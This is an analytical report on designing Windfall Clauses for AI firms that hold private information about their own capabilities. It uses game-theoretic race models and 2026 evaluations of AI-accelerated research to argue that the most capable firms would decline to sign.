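# Designing Windfall Clauses for AI firms that already have private information about their capabilities

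## What a Windfall Clause is and what AI firms know privately

A Windfall Clause is a promise an AI firm makes in advance to give away a set share of its profits, for the benefit of people in general, if those profits ever become extremely large. The promise costs the firm almost nothing unless it builds AI so productive that the firm captures a noticeable fraction of the world's income.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed a moral norm that AI far more intelligent than people should be built for the good of all humanity, and he offered the clause as a way for a company to follow that norm while still seeking profit. In his version, shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and all of humanity shares anything above it. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm practically nothing,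 because any given firm is so unlikely to reach the ceiling.

Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, turned this suggestion into a detailed proposal. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) covers the questions a company's directors would ask: what counts as a windfall, how much the firm owes at each level of profit, who distributes the money, whether corporate law lets the directors sign, and why they would want to.

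### How the obligation grows with profit

The 2020 proposal compares a firm's yearly profit before tax with gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. Its indicative threshold for windfall profits is 1% of gross world product, which is now more than a trillion dollars. A threshold tied to the world economy would still make sense if AI made the whole economy grow much faster than usual, while a fixed dollar figure might not.

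The schedule works like income tax brackets. Each rate applies only to the slice of profit that falls inside its bracket.

| Yearly profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, and gross world product that year is $268 trillion, as the OECD projects (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

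O’Keefe and colleagues meant these rates as an illustration and expected that the best schedule might look quite different. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits reached even the second bracket. Apple, with 2018 profits of about 0.06% of gross world product, would have owed nothing. The 1% bracket has a purpose of its own, though. Small payments well before any windfall would get a firm used to paying, and would make it harder for the firm to argue later that it had never meant the promise to bind it. And because the total owed rises smoothly, a firm always keeps more by earning more. (The formal models replace the whole schedule with one number, the pledged share, written τ: the fraction of the windfall that the winner must give away.)

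### Why a firm would sign

Firms sign a Windfall Clause voluntarily, so the proposal depends on their having their own reasons to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues list several. A signatory gains goodwill among customers. It may also find it easier to hire, since many AI researchers prefer to work for firms they consider responsible. One study they cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Signing also lowers the risk of hostile regulation or of a foreign government seizing the firm's assets.

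Another argument for signing is that a firm might lose the money anyway. If one company captured a large part of the world's income while many people lost their work, governments would face great pressure to tax or expropriate it. A firm that had signed would at least get credit for giving the money up. It would also benefit from the day it signed, but would pay only decades later, if ever.

The evidence on reputation and wages comes from ordinary corporate giving, and it may not carry over to a pledge of hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues seem right to treat their expectation that firms would come out ahead as an empirical prediction.

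Their main argument, which depends less on reputation, is that an early pledge is cheap. They suppose that in 2019 the firm from the example above had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, after which it would owe $488.12 billion every year forever, and that otherwise it would owe nothing. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments have a present value of $64.9 billion. Multiplied by the 1% chance, that comes to an expected cost of about $649 million. This is about one and a half times what Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year (about $414 million in the same dollars). O'Keefe and colleagues use the same reasoning in their legal case for letting directors sign, arguing that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost at the time of signing.

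But two of the inputs, the 1% and the forty-one years, are beliefs about a particular firm. If a firm puts its chance at 10% and expects the profits to begin ten years after signing, the same formula with the same yearly payment gives an expected cost of roughly $170 billion (own calculation), about 260 times as much.

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that once a firm has a clear prospect of windfall profits, the clause becomes more expensive for it and the firm becomes less likely to sign. They therefore called their project time-sensitive. This treats the problem as one of timing, to be solved by having firms sign before any of them has such a prospect. But two firms can have very different prospects at the same time, and each may know its own much better than anyone else does.

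### What a firm knows about itself in 2026

In the models of AI competition, a firm's *capability* means how fast it could build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change most of society in a practically irreversible way) if it took no safety precautions. A firm cannot observe even its own capability directly, but its staff have evidence about it from the performance of its unreleased models, the speed of its research, the results of its training runs, and its revenue forecasts.

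The best-documented case is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute (the processing power used to make a model), staffing data and employee surveys. The team still did not have full access, and it did not try the unreleased models itself.

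In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public can read that conclusion, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, the problem of private information is hard to fix with openness, because some of the facts that would show rivals how capable a firm is would also help them improve their own models.

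In a second case, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI had sped up the company's research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the episode, reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. The company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The two versions of the Risk Report give nearly the same central estimate,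 but the private one conveys more doubt about whether the factor was below two.

These two cases show that Anthropic has evidence about its own speed that its rivals and the public lack, but they don't measure how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. Both also come from a single firm that chose to let evaluators in, so they don't show how much other firms keep private.

Insiders are also unsure. Members of the METR team would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 times, or of three times. Their estimates from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and Lorica notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. A theory in which each firm knows its own capability exactly is therefore an idealisation, but the argument for taking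 private information seriously requires only that a firm knows much more about itself than its competitors do.

Several other kinds of evidence stay mostly inside the firms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, mentions the company's own tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use its models. Watching product launches is a poor substitute, because employees can use a model well before its release, or one that the firm never releases.

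Firms do publish some of their internal results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which the company compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Such figures are informative, but the firm chooses which ones to release, and readers cannot tell what else it measured and withheld.

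Revenue is a little easier to observe. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in the part of 2026 he covers. An outsider can extrapolate that trend, though it may not hold. The firm can also use its order book, its costs and the model it plans to sell next year to forecast its future profits, which determine whether it ever has to pay under a Windfall Clause.

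Outsiders also cannot count on better tests of the models they can access. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models' most important abilities for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Games with private information

Game theory can describe this situation as a game, which consists of players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

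When players know different things, economists give each player a *type*, which is what it knows about itself that the others do not. Here, a firm's type is its capability, and the other players have only probabilities about it. A strategy specifies what a player would do for each type it might be, such as "sign if my chance of a windfall is below 5%, and refuse otherwise". In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does best by following its strategy, given the probabilities it assigns to the others' types and the strategies they follow. If some players act after watching others, the equilibrium must also specify what they infer, and those inferences must be consistent with the strategies. For example, if all firms follow the 5% strategy, a rival that sees a firm sign should conclude that the firm rates its own chance of a windfall below 5%.

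A firm's decision to sign depends on its outside option, which is what it expects to get if there is no agreement. The participation constraint requires that each firm, given what it knows, does at least as well by signing as by refusing. A clause can satisfy this constraint for one type of firm but not for another.

Private information can be revealed through signalling or screening. In *signalling*, the informed side moves first. A careful driver might install a tracking device before asking for an insurance quote, hoping the insurer will infer that they drive carefully. The signal persuades only if careless drivers would not find it worth copying. In *screening*, the uninformed side moves first by offering terms. The insurer might offer a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive one with a small excess, and drivers sort themselves by choosing between them.

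The 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues discusses both signalling and terms that vary by firm, but does not analyse either as a game. It calls a signature a "convincing, costly signal" that a firm intends to develop AI ethically. This conflicts with its argument that signing early is cheap, because a firm that expects no windfall can send the same signal for almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest a variation in which firms with better prospects of a windfall would accept smaller obligations, to even out the expected cost. That could work if everyone knew each firm's prospects. If only the firm knows them, any firm, however weak, gains by claiming excellent prospects, because the claim reduces its obligations. The terms therefore fail incentive compatibility, the requirement that a firm does best by acting on its true type rather than imitating another.

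### The case that Bova, Müller and Harack left open

The main formal study of the clause, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), avoids this difficulty through its assumptions about when firms sign. It adds the clause to a model of a race in which firms skimp on safety to finish first, and examines when every firm would gain from signing. In the version with an early clause, firms sign before any of them knows any firm's capability, including its own. In the version with a late clause, they sign once they all know every firm's capability. All firms have the same information in both versions, so signing cannot reveal anything private.

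Bova and colleagues consider races in which each firm knows only its own capability, but the firms sign before they learn it. They leave out the case where firms already know their capability when they choose whether to sign. In a footnote they explain that this case is harder to analyse because pledges would "also act as a signal of their hidden capabilities", and in their conclusion they encourage others to design clauses for it. One search of preprints in December 2026 found no later paper that does so, though one may exist under another name.

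The omission also bears on one of their more encouraging results. They argue that early pledges are credible because firms that signed without knowing the state of the race would rarely want to leave once they learned it. But they assume that all capabilities become public, so their comparison does not settle whether a firm would stay in after privately discovering that it is far ahead.

The omitted case looks much like 2026. Firms that have run their own unreleased models for months know too much for an early clause, which requires ignorance. The METR redactions suggest that what these firms know is still far from being common knowledge, as the public kind of late clause requires.

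The decision to sign is hard to analyse because the reasoning is circular. A firm has to predict how its rivals will race afterwards, which depends partly on how capable they think it is. They will judge that partly from whether it signed, but what they can infer from a signature depends on which types of firm choose to sign, and that is the decision the analysis was supposed to explain. Bova and colleagues could hold everyone's beliefs fixed while comparing a firm's payoff with and without the clause, but when firms have private information, the choice to sign or refuse changes those beliefs. Even their all-or-nothing rule, under which the clause binds only if every competitor signs, does not remove the difficulty, because a single refusal cancels the agreement but rivals still know who refused when they decide how to race.

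## The race model behind the case for signing

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that firms would sign because an early pledge costs them little. Bova and colleagues make the stronger argument that a firm can gain from the clause even if it fully expects to pay, because a smaller prize gives its rivals less reason to cut corners on safety. Their argument depends on the race model they take from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

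### A race between speed and safety

In the model, n firms compete to build transformative AI first. Each firm's capability c is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ. Each firm chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a firm's score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that destroys the value of the prize for everyone.

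A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every firm. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.5, a firm with no precautions beats any fully careful rival, however capable. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for a capability gap of only a tenth of the possible range.

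How safe the firms are in equilibrium depends on what they know while they race. When no firm knows any firm's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one firm lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the firms choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case fitted AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

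When each firm knows its own capability x but not the others', equilibrium safety is s(x) = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), again capped at 1. Safety rises with capability because a very capable firm will probably win anyway and so has a lot to lose by making its own victory dangerous, while a weak firm seldom wins and so loses little by taking extra risk.

When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two most capable firms matters. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as Δ is at least es, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as s_top = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e, and still win.

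Bova and colleagues use an example with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, which they regard as neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. The published formulas give a disaster risk of zero when neither firm knows either capability, 18.75% when each firm knows only its own, and 22.9% when both firms know both (own calculation).

### What the clause changes

If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, it keeps 1 − τ and values each donated unit at 1 − e_wc, where e_wc is donation enmity. A safe victory is then worth (1 − τ) + τ(1 − e_wc) = 1 − τe_wc to the winner, as a fraction of its value without the pledge.

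A losing firm values each unit of profit its rival keeps at 1 − e. It values each donated unit at 1 − e_wc, as it would if it had won, because it cares about the causes equally whoever pays. The difference between winning and losing therefore shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. A firm deciding how much risk to take compares that difference with the value of a safe victory, which has also shrunk, to 1 − τe_wc. Dividing the difference by this value gives an effective enmity of e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc). The firms then race as they would without a clause but with this lower enmity.

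Suppose τ is 0.5 and e_wc is 0.4. A safe victory then keeps 80% of its value, and effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. In the example with public capabilities, disaster risk falls from 22.9% to 14.8% (own calculation). If firms thought donations were as bad as disaster, the second factor would equal 1 and the clause would not affect the race, because the prize and the advantage of winning it would shrink in the same proportion.

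A firm that stays out can still free-ride, benefiting from a calmer race while keeping its whole prize if it wins. Bova and colleagues solve this with the all-or-nothing rule, which they take from the economics of assurance contracts, citing work by Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman and by Alexander Tabarrok. In such a contract, people promise money for a shared good and pay only if enough others promise too. Under the all-or-nothing rule, no firm can refuse and still benefit from the others' pledges, so each needs to compare only the outcome where everyone signs with the outcome where there is no clause.

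In this comparison, the case for signing also does not depend on how likely transformative AI is. If a firm thinks a windfall has a 1% chance, the gains and costs of the clause both shrink to 1% of their size, so whichever was larger stays larger. This holds only if a firm cannot earn a windfall without risking disaster, as Bova and colleagues assume.

### Signing before anyone knows who is ahead

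When firms consider an early clause, they compare their average payoffs with and without it, across all the capabilities they might turn out to have. In the main version of the model, capabilities then become public before the race. Without a clause, each of the two firms in the example has an expected payoff of 0.578. A full pledge (τ = 1) removes all effective enmity, so the winner takes every precaution and each firm gets 1 − e_wc for certain, where e_wc is donation enmity. Firms therefore accept a full pledge if donation enmity is at most 0.42 (own calculation; Bova and colleagues give 0.4), which means they must value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more.

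More than half of that 0.42 is unrelated to safety. Each firm expects to lose half the time, and losing to a safe rival lowers its payoff by 0.5, for an average loss of 0.25. The risk of disaster adds the other 0.17. So even in a perfectly safe race, a firm that did not know whether it would win would accept a full pledge as insurance against losing, provided its donation enmity were 0.25 or less.

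A partial pledge can lower the expected payoff even when a full pledge would raise it. With donation enmity at 0.4, a full pledge raises the expected payoff from 0.578 to 0.6, but a pledge of one half lowers it to 0.575 (own calculation) because the safety gain is too small to make up for the profits given away. The brackets in the 2020 proposal require even smaller pledges. A uniform pledge of just under a tenth, the share owed by the firm with $5 trillion in profit, would lower disaster risk only from 22.9% to 21.6% (own calculation, with the same donation enmity). The schedule was designed to spread the benefits of AI rather than to slow a race, and it is far too mild for the second purpose.

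Bova and colleagues also find that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With three firms instead of two, the highest acceptable donation enmity rises to 0.54, and with five to 0.67 (own calculation). Both figures exceed the enmity of 0.5, so firms would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than donated it, because the race without a clause becomes so bad. But the model treats the race as a single choice, and firms that can observe and respond to each other may do better even without an agreement. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, although hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

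A more basic doubt is which enmity values are realistic. A firm that cares only about its own profits places no value on a donated dollar, so its donation enmity is 1 and it would refuse every pledge. If disaster means human extinction, an enmity of 0.5 is hard to believe, because the firm would have to rate a competitor's safe success halfway between winning and extinction. With enmity at 0.05, the risk without a clause would be only about 2.5%, and firms would accept a full pledge only if donation enmity were about 0.05 or lower (own calculation). The middle values that favour the clause most seem to fit a severe but survivable disaster, such as one that leads to a permanent ban on the technology, a reading that Bova and colleagues mention in a footnote.

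### Signing once all capabilities are public

With a late clause and public capabilities, the firms already know who will win and how safe the winner will be. Whether they all sign depends on the leader, because whenever the leader gains from the clause, the other firms do too.

Without a clause the leader's payoff is s_top. A pledge divides its equilibrium safety level by the factor (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc), up to the ceiling of 1. The smallest pledge that gives full safety therefore makes that factor equal to s_top, and solving for τ gives

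τ = (1 − s_top)/(1 − e_wc·s_top).

The leader then wins safely for certain, and its prize is worth 1 − τe_wc. Substituting the pledge just found turns this into (1 − e_wc)/(1 − e_wc·s_top). The leader accepts if that is at least s_top, and the condition reduces to

e_wc ≤ 1/(1 + s_top).

When this holds, the smallest pledge that gives full safety is also the clause the leader likes best.

If the gap between the two firms in the example is 0.25, the leader's safety without a clause is 0.5, so the limit on donation enmity is two thirds. If donation enmity is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% is enough for full safety. This pledge raises the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 and the loser's from 0.25 to 0.56 (own calculation).

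Since s_top is never more than 1, the limit never falls below one half. The limit averages 0.59 over all possible gaps in the example, compared with 0.42 for the early clause (own calculation). Bova and colleagues base their claim that early pledges are credible on comparisons like this, though they grant that a leader might want a weaker clause.

The example does not support this. In 56% of the possible races the gap is at least 0.5, so the leader would be fully safe anyway. The formula gives a limit of one half for these races, but the corresponding pledge is zero, so they raise the average without containing a meaningful clause. A direct test is whether a leader bound by a full early pledge would prefer to have no clause. With donation enmity at 0.4, the leader's payoff is 0.6 with the clause and s_top without it, so it would want to leave whenever s_top is above 0.6, which happens in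 72% of races. Even with donation enmity at only 0.1, the leader would want to leave in 60% of races (own calculation from the published inequalities).

Safety would suffer little, because the leaders who want to leave are those who would race fairly safely anyway. If all of them left and the rest stayed, disaster risk would be 3.3%, compared with zero if none left and 22.9% with no clause. But good causes would lose nearly three quarters of the windfalls, so the case that the clause is credible is much stronger for safety than for sharing the money.

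### Racing with private knowledge after an early pledge

Bova and colleagues write in a footnote that, except where stated, their results are the same for the other information conditions. This matters if firms sign early but each then learns only its own capability. The table gives the example's disaster risk for pledges of different sizes, with donation enmity at 0.4 (calculated for this report from the published formulas).

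| Pledged share | Risk if capabilities become public | Risk if each firm learns only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 8.5% |

As the pledge approaches 100%, the risk approaches zero if capabilities are public, but one in twelve (8.3%) if they are private. As effective enmity falls towards zero, safety in the published formula, s(x) = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), approaches x, so a firm with capability below 1 is never fully safe. Both firms have capabilities below 1 in a quarter of races. The winner's average safety in those races is two thirds, leaving a risk of one third, so the overall risk is a quarter of one third, or one twelfth.

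The explanation starts with the weakest possible firm, which is certain to lose if everyone takes full precautions. It is no worse off if it cuts its own precautions, and doing so might let it beat a rival almost as weak, so it will cut them if it has any preference for winning. This less careful firm could then overtake a slightly stronger one. The stronger firm would rather win with somewhat reduced precautions than let its rival win with fewer, so it cuts too. The same reasoning applies to firms with capabilities up to about 1. Excluding the weakest firms from the race would not help, because capability affects who wins only through differences between firms, and the weakest remaining firms would be in the same position.

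At exactly τ = 1, full safety is also an equilibrium. No firm cares who wins, so a firm that cut its precautions while the others kept theirs would only add risk. The footnote is therefore correct for a complete pledge, provided the firms settle on that equilibrium. But a real firm would surely keep some of its windfall, and in this model a clause that leaves the winner even 1% would remove only about half of the original danger. Firms would also tolerate less donation enmity under a full pledge if they expected the residual risk of one in twelve, with a limit of about 0.34 instead of the 0.39 that applies if they expect full safety (own calculation).

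All of this concerns what firms know during the race. But a firm that already knows its own capability when it decides whether to sign can no longer average over the positions it might have been in.

### Does a smaller prize slow a race?

The argument so far assumes that firms take fewer risks when there is less to win. Newer models with different assumptions mostly support this, although how much the prize matters varies greatly between them.

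Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who each decide when to deploy a system that becomes safer the longer they wait. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with being second, and making the disaster worse does not make anyone wait. Giving the loser a larger share of the prize does delay deployment, because a player deploys when the value reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of deployment, π the probability that the AI is safe and S the loser's share. As S approaches one half, this threshold rises without limit and the rush to be first disappears.

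Tan presents this as a model of a Windfall Clause, but it describes a payment to the rival, whereas the clause funds causes that benefit people in general. The difference is large, since the threshold only doubles if the winner gives half its prize to causes neither player values (own calculation). Donations come closer to the effect of sharing when the losing firm values them, which is another reason donation enmity matters so much.

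*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much the prize contributes. It models three labs that each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research. Safety research stays at 5%, so a lab controls only its speed. The labs pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If they survive, each keeps a basic business value B, and one also wins a commercial prize Π. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5 but does not guarantee a win.

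Gan bases the main numbers on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Labs that spend half their computing power on research get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. They go faster than they would jointly choose because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds for everyone, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. If one rule set the same research share for all three labs, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6%. If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each lab still counted only its own share of the danger, the period would last 55 months and the risk would be 12%.

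On those figures, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But the contest and labs' disregard for others' losses multiply each other's effects, so the share depends on which one Gan removes first. If labs already count the full danger of their own research, removing the contest closes only the last 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, the three figures are 69%, 20% and 44%. Below a starting probability of about 12%, impatience and disregard for others' losses are enough to explain the assumed speed, and the contest contributes nothing. Shrinking the prize is therefore most worthwhile if the race is very dangerous.

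These percentages also depend partly on how Gan fits the model. No one has measured how strongly the market rewards a head start, so Gan chooses the strength that makes labs devote half their computing power to research. This attributes to the contest any research that the other forces don't explain. A more useful test for the Windfall Clause is to hold that strength fixed and make the prize less important. When the prize's share of the labs' combined value falls from 50% to 25%, research falls from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%.

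To halve the prize's share in this way, the winner would have to give up two thirds of the prize, because the basic business values stay the same. If labs valued donated money at 60% of money kept, a pledge of about 42% would be enough (own calculations from Gan's set-up). But a clause that took the same fraction of both basic value and prize would not slow the labs, since everything they compare would shrink in proportion. The high threshold in the 2020 proposal therefore improves safety as well as helping to persuade firms to sign, because the clause then applies mainly to profits that only a winner would earn.

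*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models an AI race, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving the technology has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, so it might as well try to win. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a firm's choice depends on how much better winning is than losing, so lowering both payoffs equally leaves the race unchanged. The policies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list in their abstract include commitment devices, limits on resources and mergers, but not a smaller prize.

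The models differ on what happens if only one firm commits. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly promises to move more slowly and carefully should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. When one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The comparison with a lone signatory is loose, because Gan's lab limits its speed rather than giving up profits, but the result supports making the clause binding only if every firm signs.

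*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) presents an earlier model with a similar implication. Its players value the prize differently, yet all end up equally reckless, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of danger can be an equilibrium. If this is right, a clause signed by every firm except the most reckless one could leave the race as dangerous as before. Polborn also finds that additional competitors reduce recklessness, the reverse of the result in the 2026 paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, so the effect of adding competitors depends on how a model describes the danger.

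## Why the most capable firms would refuse

Firms considering an early clause all expect the same from the race, but their expectations differ once they have private information about their capabilities. A firm that knows it is well ahead expects to win fairly safely, so a calmer race is worth little to it, and the pledge will probably cost it a substantial sum. A firm that knows it is well behind gives up almost nothing by signing, because it will probably never have windfall profits to share.

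Economists call the result *adverse selection*, which means that an offer attracts mainly those from whom the other side gains least. In health insurance, the textbook case, an insurer that cannot tell healthy customers from sick ones charges everyone a price based on the average cost. The healthiest people find this too expensive and leave, which raises the average cost of covering the rest. The insurer then raises its price, and the next healthiest leave. The firms most likely to earn a windfall are in the position of the healthiest customers, and a Windfall Clause that they do not sign covers few of the windfalls it was meant for.

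### A vote between two firms

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with the clause that Bova and colleagues added, is enough to work out how far this selection goes. The two firms are the same as before, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, enmity of 0.5 and the all-or-nothing rule. This time, each firm knows only its own capability when it votes on the clause. They vote once, at the same time. Both capabilities then become public, and the firms race.

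Because both firms will know everything before they race, their votes send no signal. All the figures for this case are this report's own calculations from the published formulas.

Suppose donation enmity is 0.3, so that firms value a donated dollar at 70 cents, and the pledge covers the whole windfall. A safe victory without a pledge is worth 1. If both firms sign, the winner takes every precaution and each firm gets 0.7, whoever wins. Both firms would have signed before learning their capabilities, because each would get only 0.578 on average from racing without a pledge.

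A firm that knows its capability makes a different comparison. Against a rival of unknown strength, the race is worth 0.44 to the weakest possible firm, 0.56 to a firm in the middle, 0.69 to one with a capability of 1.5 and 0.875 to the strongest. (The value does not rise all the way. It dips to 0.41 at a capability of 0.25, because a slightly stronger laggard still nearly always loses, and by narrowing the gap it makes the winner less careful.)

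A firm's vote matters only if its rival signs, because otherwise there is no clause. The firm should therefore compare the clause's payoff of 0.7 with how it would fare in a race against a rival that is willing to sign. On these numbers, if the rival could be any firm, only firms above about 1.55, less than a quarter of them, would refuse. But if those firms refuse, a willing rival must be below 1.55. The race against such a rival looks easier, so firms above 1.30 refuse too. A willing rival must then be below 1.30, which leads firms above 1.15 to refuse, then those above 1.05, and so on.

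The unravelling stops at a cut-off x*, where a firm is exactly indifferent. If its rival signs, that rival's capability lies somewhere between 0 and x*, so the firm at the cut-off is sure to win. Its lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to x*. Without a clause it is fully safe if the lead is at least e, which is enmity. If the lead is smaller, which happens with probability e/x*, its average risk of disaster is one half. Its payoff without the clause is therefore

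1 − e/(2x*).

A pledge of τ lowers the value of the prize by τe_wc, where e_wc is donation enmity, and it lowers the expected loss from disaster by the fraction τ. The payoff with the clause is

1 − τe_wc − (1 − τ)e/(2x*).

Subtracting the first from the second leaves a gain from signing of τ × (e/(2x*) − e_wc), which is positive or zero only if

x* ≤ e/(2e_wc).

(This holds for donation enmity up to 0.5. Above that the cut-off is smaller than e, and the average risk is no longer so simple.)

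With donation enmity at 0.3, firms with capability above 0.83 refuse to sign. About 42% of firms sign, but the clause binds only if both firms do, which happens 17% of the time. The overall risk of disaster falls from 22.9% to 14.6%. An early clause with the same pledge would have reduced it to zero, as would a late public clause with its pledge fitted to the capability gap between the firms.

The clause does cover some dangerous races, since two firms below the 0.83 cut-off tend to be close together, and 48% of the races between them would end in disaster without it. But 12.5 of the remaining 14.6 percentage points of disaster risk come from races in which both firms are above the cut-off and both refuse. If their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.6, for example, the leader's safety is only 20%, and the race is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to the runner-up. Both would much rather have the clause.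 Yet each votes against it, because a rival willing to sign would be below the cut-off and therefore at least 0.67 behind, far enough for a fully safe win.

Even the firm in the middle of the capability range refuses. A clause that bound every firm would raise its payoff from 0.56 to 0.7, but it expects 0.87 from racing a rival that is willing to sign. So 77% of firms would gain from a mandatory clause, but only 42% vote for one.

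How far participation falls depends heavily on how much firms like the causes that receive the money, as the next table shows for a full pledge (own calculation).

| Donation enmity | Firms that sign | Races the clause covers | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 or less | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 39% | 9.4% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 17% | 14.6% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 10% | 17.2% |

An early clause, signed before firms have private information about their capabilities, would bring the risk to zero in every row of the table. All firms would sign it as long as their donation enmity was at most 0.42, meaning they valued a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. Once firms have that information, they all sign only if their donation enmity is at most 0.125, which means valuing a donated dollar at 87.5 cents or more.

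### Asking for less, or paying firms to join

In this example, asking for a smaller share does not change which firms refuse, because τ multiplies the whole gain from signing and so drops out of the condition for the cut-off. Halving the pledge halves both its cost to the firm at the cut-off and the danger it removes, so that firm is still indifferent between signing and refusing.

A smaller pledge therefore attracts the same 42% of firms but reduces disaster risk less. A pledge of one half lowers the risk only to 20.0%, and a pledge of one tenth lowers it to 22.5%, almost the same as with no clause (own calculation).

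An outside funder could instead pay each firm a flat sum for signing. The strongest firm expects 0.875 from the race and 0.7 from the clause, so getting every firm to sign would take a payment of 0.175 per firm. The average firm gains only 0.122 from the clause compared with the race, so the funder would pay more than the firms gain. Halving the pledge also halves the payment, to 0.0875, but it cuts the average gain by more than half, to 0.045 (own calculation).

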